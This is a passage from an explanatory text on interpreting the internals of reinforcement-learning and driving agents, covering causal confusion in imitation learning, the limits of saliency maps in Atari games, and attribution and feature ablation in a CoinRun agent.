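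Looking closely at that first step exposes a simple echo, because the copy rises one step late, but this check doesn't work for a network that plans ahead. Many driving networks output a path for the next few seconds, and the path may already end in a stop before the brake moves. A unit that reflects the finished plan, perhaps because it feeds a side output such as a predicted speed, would then rise before the braking without contributing to it. To rule this out, the researcher has to change the unit's activation while keeping the observation fixed, and see whether the plan changes.

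### Choosing the unit and the clip

People usually search a whole layer, or several, for the unit that best matches the event they care about. Suppose a network has 5,000 units, none of which has anything to do with the light, and the log contains the equivalent of 12 independent frames. About 250 units will pass a 5% significance test by chance, and roughly nine will have correlations stronger than 0.8. The best of these will look very convincing beside the video, even though the match is a coincidence.

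The simplest protection is to choose the unit on one set of episodes and test it on another. This removes most chance matches but not the lead-vehicle unit, which would match the red light about equally well in new traffic of the same kind.

Selected clips can also make a coincidence look like a cause. If an activation rises at random in one second out of five, it will rise in the second before braking in about 10 of 50 stops. Clips of three of those 10 would be persuasive, but a viewer would never see the 40 stops without a rise, or the times the activation rose and the car didn't brake. A fairer display would show every stop in the log, or a random sample of them, along with a sample of the moments when the activation rose and the car kept driving.

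In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 11 papers that made 46 claims about the behaviour of game-playing agents based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence, which in one case was just more saliency maps from other runs of the game. Some explanations couldn't be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

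Atrey and colleagues also found their hypotheses by watching episodes for unusual or interesting behaviour, which is a fine way to get ideas. But they then stated each hypothesis so that it could be shown to be false, and tested it by altering the state of the game.

### A real cause that survives ablation

Redundancy makes important units look irrelevant, the reverse of the mistakes so far. Suppose two units both respond to the closing gap, and the brake output follows whichever is higher. Ablating either one changes nothing because the other still triggers the brake, so a researcher who tests units one at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though ablating both releases the brake.

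A layer of 400 units has 79,800 pairs, so testing them all takes a lot of compute, and the backup may involve more than two units. A practical alternative is to ablate larger groups and then narrow down the ones that have an effect, although large ablations can also break a network for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

In the earlier example, ablating the closing-gap unit alone releases the brake even though the lead-vehicle unit is still active, so the researcher can rule out the lead-vehicle unit as a working backup.

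### Drivers that learned the wrong cue

A researcher can mistake a correlate of braking for its cause, and a network can learn to brake in response to a correlate instead of the cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is the best-known account of this problem in networks. It concerns behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to reproduce an expert's action from what the expert saw.

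Two imagined driving models illustrate the problem. Model A's input image shows the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B gets the same image with the dashboard covered. In the recordings, the light coincides almost perfectly with braking, so model A learns to brake when the light is on. It has low training error but fails on the road, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking. Model B has to use pedestrians or the traffic ahead, and drives well.

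*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the difference as two probabilities. In the recordings, $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$ is very high. If somebody switches the light on by hand, the probability of braking is

$$P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = P(\text{brake}),$$

which is low, because the expert pays no attention to the light. The symbol $do$ marks an intervention. An overlay of recorded driving shows only the first kind of probability.

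De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on five simpler tasks instead of building the car with the dashboard light. The tasks were MountainCar (a weak car that has to climb out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The researchers trained each network twice on the same demonstrations. In one version, the input included the expert's previous action, as an extra number or a symbol drawn on the game image. In the other, random noise replaced the number, or the image had no symbol.

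Both versions predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out recordings. When the networks acted for themselves, those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, and some never did. In Pong, the network with the extra symbol had the lower error on held-out recordings but scored worse in the game.

De Haan and colleagues cite driving results by Wang and others, from the video game GTA V, as strong evidence of causal confusion. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove worse, covering 145 units of distance against 269, with 2.94 interventions against 1.30 and 6.49 collisions against 3.38. Causal confusion would produce this result, but the evidence is less direct than that from the Atari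 tests because nobody altered the suspected cue separately.

Their remedy also relied on intervention. They trained one network to work with any subset of its input variables switched off, ran it with different subsets, and kept the variables that led to high rewards. In MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes within tens of episodes. For the Atari games, they first had another network compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. When they randomised the numbers the method had rejected in Pong and redrew the image, the symbol changed but the ball and paddles stayed in place.

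### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar failure in CARLA without adding any artificial cue. Their network received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left", and learned from an automated expert that drove well. Some of the trained cars stopped and never moved again.

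Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. A car that waits at a red light for 20 seconds contributes 400 frames at 20 frames per second, and in nearly all of them the right action is to stay still. Low speed therefore predicts "no acceleration" very accurately in the training data. A network that learns this rule will stop correctly where the expert would, but nothing in the rule will make it start again when the light turns green.

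They counted a failure as inertia when the car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before the episode timed out. The share of such failures grew as they added training data. More recordings of the same kind of driving contain more frames of stationary cars, so adding them doesn't remove the misleading pattern.

To reduce the problem, Codevilla and colleagues made the network also predict the car's speed from the image alone, so that it would learn visual signs of speed, such as free space and traffic lights, and rely less on the speed reading. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still got stuck, and they call the method "not a final solution".

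A later study, *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021), adds the inertia failure rate and the collision rate together, because a car that uses more throttle gets stuck less often but collides more.

Activations are hard to interpret while a car waits at a red light, because the red light, the stationary vehicle ahead, the zero speed and the lack of throttle all occur together. A unit that responds to any one of them will have much the same trace. The few frames just after the light turns green and the road clears help distinguish these possibilities, because the speed is still zero but the reason for waiting has gone.

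### The same shortcut in current driving models

These drivers are now seven years old, and current ones are far larger. Many are vision-language-action models, which combine a language model with camera input to produce a driving plan. Yet *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes shortcut learning as an open challenge, because a model can score competitively using only the car's own motion and the navigation command. Researchers also continue to propose remedies in training. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where human demonstrators looked, and *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a module meant to remove misleading associations from the network's internal representations.

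*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test. They studied Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that writes out its reasoning and then generates a 6.4-second path. In CARLA, they made pairs of scenes with the same recent car motion that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the car's lane.

A linear probe on the model's visual activations could distinguish scenes with an obstacle from empty ones almost perfectly. Its AUC was 0.998, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen obstacle scene higher than a randomly chosen empty one 99.8% of the time. Even so, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the space occupied by the obstacle. At 8 metres, most plans braked nearly to a stop, but too late.

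They then removed one input at a time in 120 clips of unusual driving situations. Removing the car's recent motion changed the planned movement along the road about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras. Some of that difference is expected, because predicting how far a car will travel in the next few seconds requires knowing its speed. The matched scenes are better evidence, because the speed stayed the same and the plan still responded too little to the obstacle.

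The model's written reasoning had little effect either. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%. The planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. (Turning the vehicle also changed the image, so this comparison doesn't isolate the text.)

The failure persisted in closed loop, in a simulator built from recorded drives. In 24 scenes where the car had to brake for a stopped lead vehicle, it slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the unaltered scene but still hit the vehicle in 13 of them. When Cercola and colleagues gave the path generator the obstacle's exact position and penalised paths that went past a safe stopping point, there were no collisions. They had not changed the network's weights, so the generator was already able to brake.

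In CARLA, using the obstacle's presence and distance as read from the model's own activations cut the share of paths that ran into the obstacle on new sites from 65.0% to 11.7%. The network therefore contained the necessary information in a usable form, but that information had little effect on the plan. An overlay of those activations would have shown a clear response to the obstacle just before a crash. However, the hazards were all simulated, and the full set of tests covers only one model. In a smaller test, another model, Senna, chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases whether or not the obstacle was there.

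*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Impromptu-VLA with and without its front camera image. The model also receives a text description of the car's last three seconds of motion. Without the image, its average error on recorded drives rose only from 0.311 to 0.333 metres, or 7.1%, and its safety score in closed-loop driving fell by 14.6%.

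The closed-loop figure needs some caution because the model collided in 76.6% of the scenarios even with its camera, which left little room for it to do worse. Shuffling large blocks of the image's internal representation raised the score by 8%, which suggests that changes of this size don't always reflect how well the model uses what it sees. The open-loop result is easier to interpret because it shows that a model can predict recorded driving nearly as well without seeing the road. *CADET* (2026), a method for auditing driving planners, supports this. Suppressing the road users in question changed the standard open-loop measures by less than 0.1 metres, so those measures can't show whether a planner relies on the wrong road users.

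### Correlations and ablations in one small agent

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) compared unit-action correlations with ablations. They trained an agent on three control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart, and balancing such a pole. The network that chose the actions had 400 units in its first layer and 300 in its second. For each unit, they correlated its activation with the agent's action over an episode. Then they set groups of neighbouring units to zero and repeated the measurement.

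The intact agent for the cart-and-pole swing-up performed well, although most of its units correlated only weakly with the action. Removing units 100 to 119, 5% of the first layer, made the agent fail, as did removing units 270 to 289. Most other groups of the same size had little effect when removed. After units 100 to 119 were removed, the remaining units correlated more strongly with the action.

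Meyes and colleagues suggest that strong, distinct correlations are a sign of a less robust network in this task. But at least part of the change has a simpler explanation, which is that an agent that has dropped its pole acts differently and receives different observations for the rest of the episode. Its correlations would therefore change even if its units worked as before. The pattern also varied between tasks. For the pendulum, the better-performing networks had stronger correlations.

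Larger ablations had equally uneven effects. Removing 120 first-layer units didn't affect balancing but usually harmed both swing-up tasks. In a few cases it improved the score. Meyes and colleagues suggest that when an ablation did no harm, the agent may not have needed those units or other units may have carried the same information, but their data can't show which explanation is correct.

A two-dimensional map of the whole layer's activations showed two separate paths, one for each direction of movement, and the points switched between them while the agent balanced the pole on the cart. The layer as a whole therefore distinguished left from right clearly, although single units did so only weakly.

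Meyes and colleagues didn't test whether the units with the highest correlations matter most, because they removed blocks of neighbouring units and never single ones. The order of units in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so each block was effectively a random group. Their results come from one type of agent on three small tasks, which they say strongly limits how far the findings apply. Still, in an agent like this one, the usual search for the unit whose trace best follows the action would find only a weak match, and the 20 units that the agent couldn't do without would not stand out in the overlay.

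## The Breakout tunnel: testing a story told from saliency maps

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Good players open a gap, or tunnel, at one side of the wall. Once the ball gets through, it bounces between the ceiling and the top of the bricks, scoring quickly. Trained agents often do the same. When a saliency map of such an agent highlights the gap, a viewer might naturally conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

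Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) made videos of this kind in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They expected possible tunnel sites to be bright from early in the game, but the left end of the wall lit up suddenly and stayed bright for about 70 frames. They wrote that the agent enters and exits a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

### Blurring the picture one patch at a time

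Their agent receives a grey image of 80 by 80 pixels and has two outputs, a policy and a value estimate. To find out how much the area around pixel $(i,j)$ matters, they blur it:

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

Here $I$ is the current image, $A$ is a blurred copy of it, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $M$ is strongest at $(i,j)$ and fades with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If the ball is there, blurring it gives the network less exact information about its position. Greydanus and colleagues preferred this to covering the area with a grey square, which would add its own edges and colour.

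They then run the network on both images and compare the outputs:

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(V(I) - V(I')\bigr)^2$$

$V$ is the value estimate, and $\pi_u$ stands for the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities. Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 blurred images per frame. The policy map appears on the video in blue and the value map in red.

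Suppose the logits for left, right and stay are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and blurring a patch changes them to 1.4, 0.9 and 0.1. The saliency is half the sum of the squared changes, (0.36 + 0.16)/2 = 0.26, although the agent still prefers to go left. If the blur instead raised all three logits by 0.5, the saliency would be higher, at 0.375, but the action probabilities wouldn't change, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A patch can therefore be bright on the saliency map without affecting the agent's choice.

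A dark patch is also ambiguous, because the blur affects only the current frame and this agent is recurrent, so it carries information over from earlier frames. In Pong, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle but almost nothing at the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent, but the agent may also have had a good estimate of the ball's position in memory. When they shrank the memory values by 1%, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call this result preliminary, since the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

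The tunnel region lit up in the red map, the map for the value estimate. An open gap means more points are coming, whether or not the agent did anything to open it, so we would expect a network that forecasts reward to respond to it. Later in training, the value map was bright in the upper left corner of the wall, while the policy map concentrated on the ball and paddle. This is decent evidence that the network uses the tunnel region to predict its score, but not that the agent aims for the tunnel, which is a claim about its actions.

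### What 31 students learned from the videos

Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether saliency videos help people who aren't experts. They trained agents to copy a stronger player and added a few extra pixels at the top of each frame. These pixels encoded the stronger player's most likely action for the "overfit" agents and were random for the control agents. Both kinds played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. In the saliency maps, the added pixels were bright only for the overfit agents.

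They then showed 31 students Breakout videos of one agent of each kind, first without saliency maps and then with them. After each pair of videos, the students said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| | Control agent (correct) | Overfit agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

That is an increase from 11 correct students to 18. After watching the plain video, 67.7% said the overfit agent mainly used the ball, and after watching the video with saliency, the same share said it mainly used the hint pixels.

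This is better evidence than asking people whether they liked the maps, because the question had a right answer. However, every student saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched them twice, so some of the gain could come from a second viewing. The shortcut was also very easy to display, because it was a row of marks in a fixed place. The study supports using saliency videos to spot such a cue, but it provides little evidence about whether viewers can correctly read a plan, such as digging a tunnel, from the same display.

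### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey and colleagues start their critique from a causal graph:

$$\text{game state} \rightarrow \text{pixels} \rightarrow \text{logits} \rightarrow \text{action}$$

A saliency method changes the pixels but not the game state. A claim about tunnels is about the game state, so Atrey and colleagues changed that state and had the game render the new frame. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object.

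They distinguish three kinds of intervention by what changes.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Reflecting the scene in a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Teleporting the player elsewhere |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention disturbs more than the researcher intended. Whether an edit is fat-hand depends on the concept being tested. For example, reflecting only the bricks preserves "there is a tunnel" but changes "the tunnel is on the ball's side of the screen".

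Their rule turns a story into a testable claim of the form "a set of concepts is salient, so the agent has learned some representation, which results in some behaviour". For Breakout, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, which results in it moving the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel. If the agent has learned to recognise tunnels in general, the saliency should follow the tunnel when somebody moves it.

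When Atrey and colleagues reflected the bricks from left to right, the bright pattern around the tunnel did not appear in mirror image on the other side. Reflecting the ball and paddle as well did not restore it. When they slid the wall sideways, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left, and the saliency still did not follow the tunnel consistently. They conclude that the saliency depended heavily on location and that the tunnel's appearance had coincided with it.

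This is strong evidence against reading the original map as a sign of a general tunnel detector. It is weaker evidence about aiming, because the Breakout tests compared saliency maps and did not measure where the agent sent the ball. Unlike the agent in the 2018 videos, this one had no memory, and Atrey and colleagues trained it with A2C, a related algorithm.

### Two stories from Amidar

Their other tests used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to cover a series of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, possibly because the agent uses the score to track its progress along a memorised route. This could work because the game is deterministic.

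Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, fixed it at one value, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. All four changed the agent's accumulated reward over the first 1,000 steps, usually because the agent died early. But the score's saliency over time stayed close to what it was in the unaltered game. So the map correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent, but its brightness barely indicated how much harm a particular change would do.

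For saliency maps made by masking whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, while its appendix lists three of the four as highly significant. The maps remain poorly supported despite this inconsistency. Even the largest correlation accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation, and significance tests overstate the evidence here because neighbouring game steps are nearly identical.

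The last story came from watching the videos, where enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. Atrey and colleagues measured this over 1,000 frames. With the object-masking maps, only two of the five enemies showed a statistically clear relationship between distance and saliency, and those relationships were in opposite directions. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away, they found no clear relationship.

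The blur maps give a slightly different result. The paper reports no correlation for them either, but its appendix shows a weak one in the expected direction for all five enemies, from −0.19 to −0.32. Moving the enemies removed the correlation for four of them and left one of −0.126 for the fifth. A viewer of those videos would have noticed a real pattern, but distance apparently didn't cause it for most of the enemies.

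Untested stories like these were normal at the time. Of the 46 claims in the survey mentioned earlier, only three had further experimental support. Two of these came from Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected that their agents had memorised the games. They put an extra pellet next to Ms. Pac-Man's usual path, and the agent went past without collecting it. When they turned the formation of aliens in Space Invaders upside down, the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. Both tests were simple, but they covered the agent's behaviour, which the Breakout tests left out.

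### Whether the altered scenes were too strange

A defender of the tunnel story could reply that the altered scenes were unfamiliar. An agent that always digs on the left may never have seen a tunnel on the right, and its response to one may reveal little about ordinary play. (For the memorisation claims, this is no objection, because failure in a slightly unfamiliar scene is exactly what they predict.)

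The reply has some merit, but it narrows the claim from "the agent aims at tunnels" to "the agent responds to a gap in this part of the wall", which is all that the original map could support. It also counts against saliency maps. As Atrey and colleagues point out, blurring or masking produces images that the game could not have drawn, and the network's output on them may not be meaningful. The game's own code drew their test scenes, although a wall that has slid sideways doesn't occur in normal play either.

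Researchers can measure how unfamiliar an altered scene is to an agent by letting it play on. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* after changing the colour of the Breakout bricks. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which estimate the value of each action, lost nearly all of their score. Agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly, scored about as well as before. Atrey and colleagues used an A2C agent, so this result counts slightly against the reply, although an agent may respond differently to a moved wall than to a recoloured one.

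A better test of the tunnel story would start from the agent's own games. A researcher could save moments when a tunnel was open, make copies with the gap filled in, and compare where the agent sends the ball. Filling the gap produces a wall much like one from a minute earlier, so neither version should be very strange to the agent. (The edited road scenes in the SMTS study, discussed later, raise the same worry.)

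### Later tests of saliency

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory one, and that conclusion has held up well. Later work has found more ways the maps can mislead, and the best positive results come from researchers who followed up the maps with an intervention.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods on four games, with 1,000 game states from each. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map each time. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change considerably. The original blur method depended little on the output layer's weights compared with covering patches of the image, a poor result for a method meant to explain the choice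 of action. The methods also performed quite differently depending on whether the aim was to explain the agent's preference among actions or its estimate of the state's value, which the tunnel story conflates.

In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025) kept the pixels that a map marked as important, replaced the rest with background, and checked whether the agent still chose the same action. With the blur maps, it did so in only 16.9% of cases in Super Mario Bros, but in 92.7% in a simple highway-driving simulator. With masks from their own method, VisionMask, the figures were 95.9% and 98.1%. The test favors VisionMask, which is trained to produce masks that preserve the agent's action. Here too, the masked pictures are ones that the games would never show.

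They also asked 63 people whether VisionMask's maps helped them understand the agent, and over 89% found them helpful. Unlike the question put to the 31 students, this one had no right answer. Huber and colleagues had already warned that user studies may measure only how convincing a map looks. Comparing maps with human attention has the same weakness. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes a comparison in which agents' saliency maps became more like human gaze as training progressed. The resemblance makes the maps easier to believe, but an agent may still use an object differently from a person who looks at it.

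The strongest case for saliency comes from Beylier and colleagues, who added up the saliency on each object over a fixed set of images instead of interpreting single frames. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of it for DQN and QR-DQN and about 20% for A2C and PPO. These shares matched the recolouring results. Changing the score display or the colour of the surrounding wall, both of which received little saliency, had no measurable effect on any agent. But the four algorithms also differ in other ways, so the share of saliency on the bricks isn't necessarily what made two of them fragile.

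In a version of Pong with two balls, Beylier and colleagues gave agents 100 trials in which the paddle could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this preference. They present their method as a step beyond exploratory use, but they also state that saliency alone cannot establish whether the policy uses a feature, so they also tested behaviour.

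All of these studies lack an independent account of what the network computes. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, note that Greydanus and colleagues could verify their maps only where they had planted the answer themselves, in the hint pixels. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console in software so that researchers can calculate gradients through a machine whose workings they know completely. In Space Invaders, the ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen was exactly zero, even though the joystick moves the player's cannon, because the cannon's position passes through a whole-number index that tiny changes don't affect. A gradient designed to handle the index was nonzero only at the cannon. So far, researchers can use this method to check explanations of the console, but not of an agent that has learned to play on it.

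## A CoinRun player: from watching failures to editing the network

Another way to check an explanation of an agent is to edit its network and see whether the expected mistakes follow. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) for an agent that plays CoinRun. In this game, a character runs and jumps through a level from left to right, avoiding enemies and buzzsaws, to reach a coin at the far end. The game generates a new layout for every level, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes.

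### One picture, no memory

The network receives a single colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and has no memory. A still image doesn't show how fast the figure is moving, so the game paints two small squares in the top left corner to indicate its velocity. One ranges from black (left at full speed) to white (right at full speed), and the other does the same for down and up.

This makes the agent unusually easy to read frame by frame. A viewer can see everything the network has to work with, since no earlier frame or hidden state affects what it does. This avoids the problems that stacked images and recurrent memory cause when aligning activations with frames.

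Hilton and colleagues trained the network for about two billion steps with PPO, one of the policy-learning algorithms used in the Breakout recolouring test. The network outputs a probability for each of nine actions and a value estimate. The only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, so the value estimate amounts to the probability of reaching it, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step. If success is certain but 50 steps away, the correct value is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%.

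They also designed the network to be readable. A standard design for such games has 12 convolutional layers, and theirs has five. They found that using fewer layers helped most, because the units that respond to whole objects ended up together in the third layer instead of spread over several. By the receptive-field formula given earlier, each unit in that layer takes input from a patch of 24 by 24 pixels, large enough to hold a coin and part of the wall beside it.

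### Dividing the value estimate among activations

The display shows which activations in the third layer raised or lowered the value estimate. Hilton and colleagues calculated this with integrated gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced this method to fix the problem of zero gradients at a maximum, as with the car whose brake is already fully on.

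Let $A(x)$ be the layer's activations for observation $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so that the value estimate is $V(x) = F(A(x))$. The attribution is

$$A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\bigl(\alpha A(x)\bigr)\, d\alpha .$$

The method starts with every activation at zero and raises them all in proportion to their actual values. Along the way, it measures how sensitive the value estimate is to each activation. It then averages these sensitivities for each activation and multiplies the average by the activation's actual value. Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with ten points, from $\alpha = 0.1$ to $\alpha = 1$.

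Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value estimate depends on a coin activation $c$ and a wall activation $w$:

$$F(c, w) = 0.90 + 0.06 \times \min(1,\, c + w)$$

In the current frame, $c = 1.5$ and $w = 0.5$. Their sum is 2, which is in the flat part of the function, so the ordinary gradient is zero and attributes nothing to either activation. But as both activations scale up from zero, their sum stays below 1 for the first half of the path. The sensitivity to each activation is 0.06 over that half and zero over the rest, so it averages 0.03. The coin's attribution is therefore 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.045, and the wall's is 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015. These add up to 0.06, the amount by which the value estimate exceeds its starting point of 0.90.

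The attributions always add up in this way, apart from errors in approximating the integral, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. But different ways of dividing the credit can add up to the same total, and completeness doesn't establish that one of them is uniquely correct. For example, if the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while a rival method based on Shapley values, from the economics of cost sharing, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. They had also argued that their method is the only one of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work produced counterexamples to those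 claims, and gives four other sets of conditions that do single out integrated gradients.

The starting point matters too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that a path from zero can begin among inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the gradients mean little, even though the attributions still sum to the correct total. Hilton and colleagues started from zero because the network's output there was of the same order as its average value estimate. This was a sensible check, but probably no frame of the game switches off the whole layer, so the early part of their path has the same weakness.

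### From 32 channels to a few colours

The third layer has 32 channels, too many to show at once. Hilton and colleagues reduced them with non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF, which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller ones:

$$X \approx W H, \qquad W, H \ge 0$$

They took a few thousand observations from the agent's games and computed the attributions for each. Each row of $X$ is one position in one observation, and each column is a channel. Each row of $H$ is a group of channels that tend to receive credit together, and $W$ gives the strength of each group at each position. Attributions can be negative, which NMF doesn't allow, so they put the positive and negative parts in separate rows.

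Applying NMF to attributions instead of activations favours channels that affect the value estimate over channels that are merely active. Most of the groups consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the method mainly selected the most important channels.

Hilton and colleagues named each group by looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly. With four groups, the labels were "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". These labels are human summaries of a limited number of patches, so they can leave things out. For example, the coin feature also responded strongly to the white square in the corner that marks full speed to the right.

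In the finished display, each feature has a colour. One copy of the frame shows where features raised the value estimate ("good news") and another shows where they lowered it ("bad news"). The viewer can step through the episode using video controls and a timeline of small frames. The display also shows the value estimate, the action probabilities and the action taken. The approach follows *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which argued for combining attribution, pictures of features and dimensionality reduction in one interface.

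The attribution was concentrated in very few places. In one example frame, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of it. Hilton and colleagues therefore blurred the coloured spots so that their size would indicate their strength, which made their locations somewhat less precise.

### A hidden buzzsaw and two false objects

The trained agent failed on fewer than 1% of levels. In one of those failures, the agent is in mid-air when an enemy passes in front of a buzzsaw and hides it. While the buzzsaw is hidden, the agent steers too far right. The buzzsaw then reappears too late for the agent to avoid hitting it.

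This explanation is fairly convincing because the network has no memory and receives only the current image, so it can't respond to an object outside that image. Other causes may also have played a part. The agent picks its actions at random according to their probabilities, and Hilton and colleagues say that unlucky picks often contributed to failures. They also chose their examples by hand. Replaying the same jump without the enemy would show whether the agent steers differently when the buzzsaw stays visible.

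To find errors that didn't end in failure, they searched for steps with an unusually high or low advantage estimate, a measure of how much better or worse things went than the network had predicted. They used a common version called generalised advantage estimation. It starts from the surprise at each step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t ,$$

and adds up the surprises from that step onwards, with less weight on later ones:

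$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is 0.999 and $\lambda$ is 0.95. A large value means either that something unexpected happened or that the value estimate was wrong.

One of the frames they found this way had a value estimate of 98%, while the frames around it had estimates of about 95%. The surprise at that frame is 0.999 × 0.95 − 0.98, or about −0.03, as if the agent had just made a serious mistake. On the frame before, the upward and downward surprises nearly cancel, so the search identifies the right frame. The display showed the coin feature responding to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall.

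In another frame, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% for one step. The buzzsaw feature responded to the grey-blue figure, which was crouching against a mottled background. A real buzzsaw was also in view, but the figure accounted for most of the drop.

Hilton and colleagues call these cases hallucinations. Both were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so someone watching only the game would have seen nothing unusual. The advantage estimates and the overlay were both needed to find them. Hilton and colleagues report only a couple of these errors, and a search for extreme values can't show how common they are.

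### Removing the buzzsaw feature

The explanations so far came from watching, like the story about the Breakout tunnel. Hilton and colleagues then tested part of their reading by editing the weights. If $v$ is the direction among the 32 channels that corresponds to the buzzsaw feature, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes that direction from any set of activations and leaves the rest alone. They built $P$ into the weights of the next layer, so that the rest of the network no longer received the feature. Since the direction was almost a single channel, this was close to disconnecting that channel. They made a second network in the same way, without the feature for enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that ended in failure, by cause.

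| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature increased the number of levels failed because of buzzsaws from 37 to 1,276, but did not increase failures from enemies. This rules out the usual objection to ablation, that the edit damaged the network in general, because general damage would have caused more collisions of every kind. The other edit was slightly less selective and also increased collisions with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can change direction.

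The result also goes beyond what the display had shown. Hilton and colleagues chose the feature for its effect on the value estimate, which plays no part in choosing actions during a game. The edit changed the agent's actions, so it shows that the policy used the feature as well. (Tests on the GTRS driving planner, discussed later, show why this can't be assumed of every active feature.)

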